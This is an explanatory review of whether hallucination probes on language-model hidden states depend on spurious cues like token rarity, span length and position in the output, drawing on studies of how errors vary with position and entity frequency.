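# Testing whether hallucination probes rely on token rarity, span length and position

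## What hallucination probes do and when a predictor is spurious

Large language models sometimes write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. These include invented people, made-up citations and wrong dates. In a long answer, false statements are mixed with true ones, so a warning about the whole answer doesn't tell a reader which name or date to check. A hallucination probe is meant to locate the false parts with little extra computation. It is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while it writes and scores each piece of the text for the risk that it belongs to a false statement.

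Errors in long answers tend to cluster, for instance late in the text and on obscure subjects. A probe could therefore score well by tracking position in the answer or how rare the words are, without distinguishing a true rare name from a false one. Whether a given probe does this has to be tested, because the usual performance figures do not show it.

### From hidden states to a score

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. "London" is usually a single token, while an unusual surname may break into five or six. For each token, every layer of the model computes a hidden state, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. The hidden state depends on that token and everything before it, so it can carry information about the topic, the grammar, the familiarity of a name and the length of the answer so far.

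A linear probe takes the hidden state h at one token, from one chosen layer, and computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, as long as h. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, so that p is high on tokens labeled "false or unsupported" and low on the others. Consecutive tokens with that label form a hallucinated span.

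This procedure does not guarantee that w detects truth. Suppose one component of the hidden state grows as the answer gets longer, and late tokens are more often false. A positive weight on that component will then improve the fit, even though the component holds no information about any particular fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that probes in general can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with their target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

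A more flexible classifier may not help. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes capture only shallow local patterns and proposes a neural network instead. But *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which non-linear probes were more prone to memorising surface patterns. A more powerful probe could therefore score higher because it captures more than shallow patterns or because it memorises them better.

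### What the headline numbers measure

The running example comes from Obeso and colleagues (2025). They had Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, answer prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Another language model with web search labelled the names, dates, figures and citations in those answers. The linear probe scored each labelled span by its highest-scoring token, and reached an AUROC of 0.87 and a recall of 0.65 at a false positive rate of 10%.

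AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen false span scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't determine the score above which a span should be flagged. Recall at a fixed false positive rate uses a specific threshold, set here so that 10% of true spans are flagged, and measures the share of false spans above it. For example, if 200 of 1,000 spans were false, a recall of 0.65 would mean 130 errors caught and 70 missed, with 80 true spans wrongly flagged.

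On the same answers, token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.71 and a recall of 0.30. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so it needs no training on labels. Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how far they disagree in meaning, also reached an AUROC of 0.71. A variant of the probe that trains small extra weight matrices inside the language model did better still, at 0.90. Hidden states have a large advantage over these measures of uncertainty. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues also found hidden states highly predictive of factuality in long text.

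The comparison does not show where the advantage comes from. An AUROC of 0.87 reflects how often a random false span scores higher than a random true one. Such a pair may consist of a false date at the end of an answer about an obscure chemist and a true name at the start of an answer about a famous one. Many of these pairs are easy to rank correctly without knowing anything about either person. Obeso and colleagues report similar performance across entity types and good transfer between models, but neither result holds position or rarity fixed.

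### Four spans in an invented biography

A small example shows how far surface regularities can carry a detector. Imagine that a model, asked about a fictional botanist, writes:

> Edith Marlow grew up in London and trained as a botanist. Her first employer was David Wilson, who sent her abroad. There she catalogued orchids with Eulalia Quispehuamán. She published her only monograph in 1974.

In this example, London and Eulalia Quispehuamán are correct, but the employer was someone else and the monograph came out in 1968. The first detector scores a span only by its position, dividing the position of its first word by 35, the number of words in the text. The second scores only by rarity, from 1 for the most common of the four expressions to 4 for the rarest, using an assumed ranking.

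| Span | Truth | Position score | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | true | 0.17 | 1 |
| David Wilson | false | 0.46 | 2 |
| Eulalia Quispehuamán | true | 0.77 | 4 |
| 1974 | false | 1.00 | 3 |

Two false and two true spans make four false-true pairs. Position ranks three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and fails only where the false employer comes before the true colleague. If those two names had appeared in the opposite order, the same detector would have scored 1.0, even though it still used no information about botany. Rarity ranks two pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. It also ranks a true name, Eulalia Quispehuamán, above every other span, so any threshold low enough to catch an error also flags that name.

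Four spans are too few to show how well rarity predicts hallucination in real data, where it may well do better than chance. A detector that tracks position can easily get the early true name and the late false date right, so success on them is weak evidence that it tracks anything more. The rare true name and the common false one are more informative, because a detector that relies on rarity would get them wrong.

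David Wilson may be difficult for another reason too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and much less whether the result is true. On that account, detection works best when an output is detached from what the model has learned about the subject, and is less reliable when the error comes from a familiar but wrong association. Such errors were more frequent on popular topics. A common name is not the same as a popular topic, but if the model wrote "David Wilson" because it strongly associates him with botany, a probe might fail to flag the name for reasons unrelated to word frequency.

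### When a predictor is spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if two things vary together by accident or because a third thing drives both, not because one causes the other. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found that researchers object to a correlation for four reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. They also point out that a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tide and the brightness of the night, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness, even though neither causes the other.

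The causal definition is awkward to apply to hallucinations because some surface features probably do help cause them. A model that saw little text about a subject had less to learn from, so the subject's rarity may cause the model's ignorance. Rarity is then a reasonable warning for someone deciding whether to trust a whole answer. But it is a poor guide to which statement within the answer is false, because the subject is equally rare in every statement about it.

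*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes features by their probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency. The first is high if changing the feature would change the label, and the second is high if introducing the feature would produce the label. The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. A film title in a review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a favourable verdict. The word "not" is often necessary, since a reader who ignored it would misread the review, but it is never sufficient by itself. Position in the biography is like the film title, because moving "London" to the last line would leave the statement true. Rarity fits the scheme less neatly, but it is clearly not sufficient, because being unusual does not make a name false.

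For testing probes, a narrower definition is enough. A spurious predictor is a feature that correlates with the error label in the data at hand but cannot tell true spans from false ones once it is held fixed. Taken by itself the second half is trivially true, since a constant ranks nothing. It has consequences when one asks what else a probe uses. Write f for the surface feature and e for any further evidence in the hidden state about the statement in question. Bayes' rule then gives

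log odds(false | f, e) = log odds(false | f) + log [ P(e | false, f) / P(e | true, f) ].

The first term on the right is the base rate of error among spans with that position or rarity, and the second is what the evidence adds. A probe that has learned only the first term can rank spans with different values of f, but its AUROC falls to 0.5 among spans that share the same f, whereas a probe that has learned the second term can still rank those spans.

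A detector can beat chance using only the difference in base rates between groups. Suppose 40 of 100 spans about obscure people are false, compared with 10 of 100 about famous people. A detector that scores every obscure-subject span 1 and every other span 0 has an AUROC of 0.70 across all 200 spans, about the same as token entropy on LongFact, but only 0.5 within each group.

A good probe need not ignore f, because a base rate is legitimate information. Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary features from a model's representations hurt its performance considerably. The problem arises when a probe captures little beyond the base rate but its users believe it detects false statements. That mistake does more harm as probes are used for more tasks. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a training pipeline in which probes flag hallucinated entities and then predict the reward for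 corrections and retractions. If such probes relied on rarity, the training could push a model away from unusual names even when they are correct.

### Predicting, correlating and depending

Three claims are easy to confuse, though each can be true without the next: that a feature predicts errors, that a probe's score correlates with the feature, and that the probe depends on the feature. A probe depends on a feature if its score would change when the feature changed but the truth of the statement did not.

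Whether a feature predicts errors depends only on the text and its labels, so it can be tested without a probe, by counting errors by position and rarity or by building a detector from surface features alone. The result is the baseline for judging the probe. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that leaked into training data, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes a similar point, that strong results from hidden states do not show that those states add anything to the information already available from the model's output.

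A correlation between a probe's score and a feature is weak evidence that the probe relies on the feature, because an ideal probe would show it too. In the 200-span example, a detector that scored every false span 1 and every true span 0 would have a correlation of 0.35 with the subject's obscurity, because more of the errors are about obscure subjects. Comparing true and false spans from the same position band, or of the same rarity, gives stronger evidence. The feature cannot produce the ranking inside a band, so an AUROC above 0.5 there must come from something else.

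To test whether a probe depends on a feature, researchers can change that feature while keeping the fact the same, then score the text again. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes how SAPLMA, a well-known early classifier trained on hidden states to recognise true statements, dropped to chance accuracy when researchers negated the test sentences. SAPLMA had apparently learned something closer to "true and contains no negation".

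In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested all three claims on image captions, where an error is an object that is not in the picture. Position alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the best detector. The scores of four detectors correlated with position at 0.70 or more. To test whether detectors depend on position, the team deleted the sentences before an object and rescored it. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removes their content but keeps the object in about the same position. Comparing the results separates the effect of position from the effect of losing context.

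Position accounted for about 98% of the fall in score for a detector that sums the attention weights from a word to the earlier words of the caption. It accounted for only about 20% for another detector, which compares the hidden state of a word with those of the image patches, although that detector's score was also highly correlated with position. The correlations alone would not have revealed this difference. Neither detector is a trained probe, so the percentages do not apply to the probe of Obeso and colleagues. If anything, a trained probe has more opportunity to rely on position, because its weights are fitted to the labels that position predicts.

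## Measuring how errors vary with position in the output

To test whether errors depend on position, researchers label the claims in a set of answers as true or false, record each claim's position, and plot the error rate against position. Several studies have found that text further into an answer is less accurate, but they measured position in different ways and disagree about the cause.

### Choosing the axis and the unit

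Absolute position is the number of tokens, sentences or claims from the start of the output. Relative position is that number divided by the output's length, so 0.5 is the middle of any answer. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), a study of models that describe images, uses relative position and reports a marked increase in errors towards the end.

Error rates by absolute position are misleading when answers differ in length, because only the long answers reach the late positions. Suppose half the answers have 5 sentences, with a 5% error rate at every position, and the other half have 15 sentences, with a 15% error rate at every position. Position has no effect in either group, but pooling them gives an error rate of 10% for sentences 1 to 5 and 15% for sentences 6 to 15. If position is measured as a fraction of answer length, the pooled error rate is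 12.5% throughout, because every answer contributes to every part of the range.

Relative position can hide effects that depend on absolute position. The last fifth of a 100-word answer starts at word 81, and the last fifth of a 500-word answer starts at word 401. If errors became common after word 300 in any answer, averaging over these two would blur the effect. A probe that scores tokens as the model writes them can also read absolute position more directly than relative position, which depends on the final length. The probe has no access to that length, except where the hidden state reflects a word limit in the prompt or some plan for the answer.

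The safest approach is to plot errors against absolute position separately for answers of similar length. Researchers can sort finished answers into length groups or fix the length in the prompt. Within each group, absolute and relative position differ only in scale, and the early and late claims come from answers about the same subjects.

The pattern also depends on whether errors are counted by sentence or by claim. A sentence usually counts as false if any claim in it is false, so sentences with more claims are more likely to count as false. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a sentence with five claims is false 41% of the time and a sentence with two claims 19% of the time. A curve drawn by sentence could therefore fall towards the end of an answer just because later sentences contain fewer claims. Something similar may happen in image captions. In *HalDec-Bench*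 (2026), a collection of labelled captions, incorrect sentences are most frequent in the second to fourth positions, and later sentences are often closing remarks with little detail to get wrong.

Counting errors by token gives a long name more weight than a short one. Counting them by claim avoids this but requires a reliable way to split text into claims. It also requires dividing the number of errors at each position by the number of claims there, because the raw error count partly reflects how many claims the model makes there.

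### How much accuracy falls

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) trained a model to summarise hospital stays from clinical notes. Six clinicians checked 29 of its summaries, marking each diagnosis, drug, procedure or planned action as correct or mistaken. They found mistakes in 18% of these items, and the share was higher in later sentences.

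The summaries averaged only about eight sentences, so the data for late positions come from the few longer ones. The summaries' topic also shifts from a dense medical history to procedures and discharge instructions. Adams and colleagues suggest this shift as an alternative explanation to a general weakness in writing long outputs, and the plot is consistent with both.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, controlled length much more closely. They had four models summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The target length was 100 to 200 words for short summaries and about 30% of the source's length (as many as 2,000 words) for long ones. They discarded repetitive outputs and kept summaries of comparable length.

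To score a summary, they used a language model to split each sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A second model estimated how strongly each passage of the source supported each fact, and the highest estimate became the fact's score. The team then divided every summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. The table shows their results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles, averaged over the eight source lengths. The last column is the mean score of the first four parts minus the score of the final part, in percentage points.

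| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Final drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 |

Llama and GPT-4o mini have the same final drop, but Llama's scores stay level for the first four-fifths of the summary and then fall, while GPT-4o mini's decline throughout. The paper's main text prints the GPT-4o mini series under Llama's name, but its appendix twice gives Llama the scores shown above. Mistral's long summaries have almost no drop.

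Yang and colleagues describe the effect as more severe in long summaries, but the results in their appendix support this only for some models. In short summaries, the average final drop was 6.6 points for Llama, 5.3 for Qwen, 9.7 for GPT-4o mini and 4.8 for Mistral. GPT-4o mini's drop was slightly larger in short summaries than in long ones, and Mistral had a clear drop only in short ones. The drop also varied somewhat with the kind of document. In Llama's long summaries, it averaged 8.2 points for medical papers and 5.4 for government reports.

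The scoring method may give a low score to a fair closing sentence that draws a whole document together, because no single passage supports it. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. Scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. This is evidence against the summary form itself causing the low scores at the end, although the human writers may have written fewer sweeping conclusions.

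Accuracy can fall more steeply with position when a model answers from memory than when it summarizes a source. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used a language model to write five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. They put the questions to 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, both one at a time and combined in a single prompt. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, an average of about five percentage points per position.

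Every combined answer has the same five places, so differences in length cannot create this slope. But the places follow the order of the requests in the prompt, which only approximates position in the output. The judge also scored missing facts as wrong, which penalises a model that stops early or skips a request. The later questions may also be harder, since a question writer working through an article could easily start with the central facts. In the example that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues print, the first question asks when the First Punic War took place and the last asks what Hannibal famously brought into Italy. The accuracy of the isolated questions at each place would show whether later questions are harder, as would results from a shuffled order, but the paper reports neither.

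Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, varied the total length instead. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and checked each atomic fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, a web search. Factual precision, the share of facts supported by these sources, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

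These figures average over whole answers, so they understate how much less accurate the added text is. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and facts are evenly spread, the other 400 words must have a precision of about 89.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also report precision by sentence for one set of biographies: 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second, and an average of 90.8% for all sentences after the first. Most of the decline happens between the first and second sentences. The first sentence usually gives a name, an occupation and a date of birth, which are among a person's best-documented facts. Plotting precision across five parts of the output would have hidden how early the decline occurs, and calling it a late-error effect would be misleading.

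### Why later claims might be less accurate

There are four main explanations for the decline. Earlier errors may lead to later ones, because a model builds on what it has already written. The growing context may make it harder for the model to keep to the facts or the source. The model may run out of facts it can recall reliably and fill the requested length with doubtful ones. Or it may state the most prominent facts first.

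How one should judge a probe that uses position depends on why errors vary with position. If models run out of facts or start with the prominent ones, position has no effect of its own, and a doubtful claim would be just as doubtful at the start of the answer. If a long context itself causes mistakes, the same claim is more likely to be wrong later in the answer, and position is a partial cause of error.

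Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones by altering the first sentence of each biography and letting GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of the second fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Precision over everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

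This is good evidence that a false opening doesn't generally make the rest of a biography less accurate, but weaker evidence about errors that later facts depend on. Changing an actor's birth date by a year doesn't alter his films or marriages, whereas giving him the wrong profession would affect almost every later sentence. The intervention was also mild, since most facts in the altered sentences remained true.

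Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report an apparently opposite result, which they call momentum. A model's chance of getting the next fact right rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as confirmation that errors snowball, meaning that making a wrong claim leads the model to defend or extend it.

But such streaks appear even when no answer influences the next. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and earlier answers don't affect later ones. Its overall accuracy is 45%. After four correct facts, the chance that the next is correct rises to 70%, because such a streak almost always comes from a topic in the 70% half. After three wrong facts, the chance drops to 23%. The real data contain this kind of mixture by design, since half the topics come from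 Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed.

Zhao and colleagues used a measure that largely removes the problem. For each biography they wrote a series x₁, x₂, …, with 1 for an unsupported fact and 0 for a supported one, and computed the autocorrelation at lag k:

rₖ = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the error rate of that biography. Subtracting it prevents a biography with errors throughout from counting as evidence that errors follow errors. The autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero at longer distances. Neighbouring facts often concern the same event, so even the 0.1 need not mean that one error caused the next. The momentum figures fit the snowball explanation, but they also fit others. The altered openings and the autocorrelation both suggest that the effect in biographies is small and short-lived.

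In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers in which further claims followed a first wrong fact, replaced that fact, and had the model rewrite the rest. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error dropped from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when asked separately, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. Later errors in these answers seem to depend heavily on which claim they followed and hardly at all on whether that claim was true. The study is small and used answers chosen because they had gone wrong, so it shows that errors can spread but not how often they do.

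The effect of growing context is easier to isolate. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words about the person's career, and they scored only the career section. A few hundred words of extra context did not measurably lower its precision, which was 92.5% after about 100 words and 92.3% after about 400. When the preceding section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly with length.

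That range is short compared with the source documents in the summary study, which had up to 8,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues suspect that most models' attention shifts from the source to their own output as they write. In Llama, they measured nearly four times as much attention weight for the final sentence as for the first and middle ones. In Mistral, whose long summaries did not deteriorate, the weights were about equal, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

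The same team found some further support when they summarised the source in chunks and merged the results, which reduced Llama's final drop from 10.3 points to 2.0. Chunking shortens the context at each step, but it also gives each chunk its own space in the summary, so the experiment does not show that attention is the cause.

To test whether models run out of facts, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of someone's life with 400 words split between two parts. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same two topics in equal amounts. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Precision for early life and career, for example, rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. The length was the same, so the improvement must come from asking for less about each topic. This is the best direct evidence for any of the four explanations, although it comes from one model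 and one kind of text.

The result does not rule out the explanation that models name prominent facts first. Like the explanation that models run out of facts they know well, it assumes that a model knows some facts well and half remembers others. It differs in attributing errors to the order in which the model gives the facts rather than to how many the user asks for. The very accurate opening sentences in the biographies suggest that order matters even before the model could have run out. Asking for the same facts in a random order would help to separate the two explanations, because if prominence were responsible, the same facts would be wrong in their new positions.

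### When the pattern holds

Errors do not always concentrate late in the output. Mistral's long summaries barely show this pattern, and the worst sentences in the *HalDec-Bench* image captions are near the beginning.

A decline is most likely when a prompt calls for more text than the model has good material to fill, or when facts are listed in descending order of importance. In summaries of long documents, a decline appeared in three of the four models at both lengths. In GPT-4o's biographies, the decline is a few points, most of it after the opening sentence. Nearly all of these measurements come from small or older models, so the slope for a current large model could be quite different and has to be measured on that model's own answers.

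Even a steep change in error rate with position helps a detector rather little. If the rates in the study with five requested facts go from 51.3% to 30.1% in even steps, a detector that scored each fact only by its position would have an AUROC of about 0.59. For the GPT-4o mini summaries, treating the scores as shares of true claims gives about 0.55. Position reached a much higher AUROC of 0.80 in the image captions of Chen and colleagues, but no slope measured here for text comes near that. If the answers used for the probe of Obeso and colleagues have a slope similar to those for text, position alone cannot explain the probe's AUROC of 0.87. It could still add to the score when combined with other surface features, such as the rarity of a name.

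## Measuring how errors vary with rarity and with numbers, dates and names

Rarity is harder to define than position. It has at least four measures, and they can rank the same names in opposite orders, so anyone testing whether a probe relies on rarity has to specify which measure they mean.

### Four quantities called rarity

Token frequency is the number of times a token occurs in a reference corpus. A model's tokens are character sequences that are common in text, so even an unfamiliar name usually consists of fairly common pieces. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, give the example of "Manifesto", which the models they studied split into "Man", "if" and "esto".

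Common tokens can still form a sequence that never appears in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues counted token sequences in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens used to train their models. Every individual token in their test questions occurs in the corpus, but in one set of questions, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences do not, including ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him".

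The second quantity is the frequency of the whole name, added up over the different ways of writing it. The third is how often the subject and the fact occur together, for instance the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The fourth is the probability the model assigned to each token when generating it. This probability depends on all the preceding text, so it can change from one answer to the next, unlike the other three quantities.

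Suppose that Edith Marlow, the fictional botanist introduced earlier, appeared in thirty documents of a model's training data. The four quantities might then look like this for three expressions in her biography:

| Expression | Truth | Its tokens | Whole expression | Together with Marlow | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Wilson | false | common | common | never | fairly high |
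| Eulalia Quispehuamán | true | common | very rare | often | low for the first piece, then high |
| 1974 | false | common | common | never | middling |

Token frequency does not distinguish the three. The true colleague looks most suspect when judged by the frequency of the whole expression and least suspect when judged by co-occurrence.

Computing the model's probability for a span of several tokens also requires a rule for combining the token probabilities, and the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose the model gives "David" a probability of 0.10 and then "Wilson" 0.20. For the rarer name Eulalia Quispehuamán, it gives the first token 0.02 and each of the four remaining tokens 0.95. Multiplying yields 0.020 for David Wilson and 0.016 for Eulalia Quispehuamán, so the rare name looks slightly less certain. The geometric mean, which corrects for the number of tokens, yields 0.14 and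 0.44, which makes the rare name look much more certain. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean.

### Counting names and facts

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted how often names occur in Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus used to train the open OLMo models. For each entity in a large subset of the Wikidata database, the researchers searched the corpus for every known alias and added up the matches. An ordinary text search took 20 hours for 100 entities, so they built a compressed index that took 20 minutes. About two-thirds of the English names occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

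String matching can miscount mentions of a person, because a search for "David Wilson" counts every David Wilson and misses texts that refer to the intended one in another way. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the frequency of an entity from the frequency of each written form of its name. For Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, it finds that accuracy rises with both frequencies but correlates more strongly with the entity's.

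To count facts, researchers need to know which person or place a text refers to. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of text to match each mention to a database entry, which took about three weeks. For each question in two quiz datasets, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. They then read one of these documents for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% or so were of no use. These counts are noisy, but they come closest to measuring how often a model could have learned the fact.

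Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers often estimate how frequently an entity appears in it by using a proxy, such as the number of Wikidata statements that involve the entity. He, He and colleagues compared Wikidata counts with counts from the Dolma corpus, both on a logarithmic scale, and found a correlation of only 0.29. The square of this correlation is about 0.08, so the Wikidata counts account for about 8% of the variation in the Dolma counts. Matching true and false names by their Wikidata counts would therefore leave most of the difference in corpus frequency.

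When a model's training data is secret, counts from an open text corpus are a much better proxy than counts from a database. Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts across four large corpora and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Counts from Wikipedia alone correlated with those from the four corpora at 0.87 to 0.91. The researchers had discarded questions with no relevant documents, so the agreement may be weaker for the rarest facts.

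Two other proxies recur in work on long answers. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) uses the monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page, which are easy to obtain but measure what readers look up. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) use the perplexity of the name, which measures how badly a language model predicts the name's tokens. They compute it with Llama-3-8B and no surrounding text. This mixes the name's frequency with the model's probability for its tokens. An obscure company named with two everyday words could easily get a lower perplexity than a well-known drug with an odd spelling.

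### Errors about rare subjects

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on quiz questions rises steeply with the number of documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the team looked at how well people answered the same kind of question with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the rarest facts. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that missing documents cause wrong answers, and that the link between co-occurrence and accuracy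 is more than a correlation.

The frequency of a name is a poor substitute for the frequency of a fact. Among questions whose subject and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the frequency of the subject or of the answer. A famous person can have little-known facts, so a test that holds only name frequency fixed does not control for how rare the fact is.

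Co-occurrence does not fully explain the errors either. He, He and colleagues asked models to confirm true statements such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona", and then the same statements with the names exchanged. For marriages between a very frequent name and one that occurs fewer than 1,000 times, OLMo2-32B confirmed 71% when the frequent name came first and 45% when the rare one did. Both versions contain the same names and state the same fact, so neither name frequency nor the number of shared documents can explain the difference. Part of it may come from a tendency to answer no to any question about an unfamiliar person, which the test could not rule out because it contained no false statements. If the asymmetry carries over to free writing, a model would be less reliable about a marriage when writing the obscure spouse's biography than when writing the famous spouse's.

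For long answers, most evidence comes from biographies. *FActScore* (2023) introduced the now standard method of checking each atomic fact separately, and grouped the people by how often they appear in training data. For every model tested, factual precision fell as the people became rarer. It fell by 50% in relative terms even for Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it answers.

*Sample, Align, Synthesize*, a later study, fits the same pattern. It divides people into five equal groups by page views and combines several drafts of each person's biography. Biographies of the most-viewed people score highly at every setting of the method, while those of the least-viewed benefit from a strict setting that keeps only what appears in the vast majority of drafts.

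Refusals complicate comparisons of error rates across frequency bands. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) describes a model that, after training for factuality, refused more often to write about rare people and almost never refused for frequent ones. It also wrote less about unfamiliar people when it did answer. The biographies that remain in the rare band are then mostly of people the model had information about, so accuracy in that band overstates the model's knowledge of rare people.

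*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* shows that refusals can change how models rank on precision. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues had 15 models write about 7,919 entities that real users had mentioned to a chatbot, half of them without a Wikipedia page. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4% against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but it answered for only 73% of the entities. On the entities that none of the five leading models refused to write about, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Claude 3 Haiku 93.7%.

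The same study found that models without web search did markedly worse on names with high perplexity. That comparison gave an answer full marks only if every fact in it was correct, and gave refusals zero. The decline therefore combines more errors with more refusals, so its size doesn't measure the change in the error rate. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues also reviewed facts that their automatic checker had marked as unsupported, and found that 19% to 27% were not mistakes. If such wrong labels are more common for topics with little information on the web, they would exaggerate the effect of rarity.

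A comparison between bands also has fewer independent observations than facts, because a model's statements about one person tend to be right or wrong together. *It's All Training* (2026) therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole entities, of which it has 500. Suppose a band has 20 people with 40 facts each, and the correlation between facts about the same person is only 0.1. The standard formula divides the sample size by 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 800 facts provide about as much information as 163 independent ones.

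The rarity of a question's subject is a moderately useful clue for a detector. Suppose half of all questions had about 10 relevant documents, half had about 10,000, and BLOOM answered each half with its usual accuracy for that number of documents. Flagging the rarer half would give an AUROC of about 0.66. This figure measures how well rarity separates wrongly answered questions from correctly answered ones, not false statements from true ones within a single answer. It also depends on the two groups' document counts differing by a factor of a thousand.

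### When the generated words are frequent

The studies above mostly count how often the subject of the question or the correct answer appears. A probe reads what the model wrote, which may be neither. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the frequency of the words the model wrote predicts errors, and their results do not fit the idea that rarer words are more likely to be wrong.

The team had two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answer short questions from three datasets. For two datasets, the model answers from memory, and for the third, it takes the answer from a passage. The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it didn't exactly match a reference answer. In a second analysis, they counted it as hallucinated if it overlapped too little with a reference answer. They looked up every sequence of up to five tokens from the questions, the shorter sequences from the answers,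 and each whole answer.

When the model answered from memory, questions made of frequent sequences got better answers, but the AUROC was only about 0.6. When it had a passage, there was no measurable relation. Among less frequent answers, which tended to be genuine names, higher frequency went with correctness, but very frequent answers were often hallucinated.

One possible reason is that a model with no specific memory of the answer guesses something common. If so, "David Wilson" would be a typical error, while a name as unusual as "Eulalia Quispehuamán" would more often come from memory, because a model would be unlikely to guess it.

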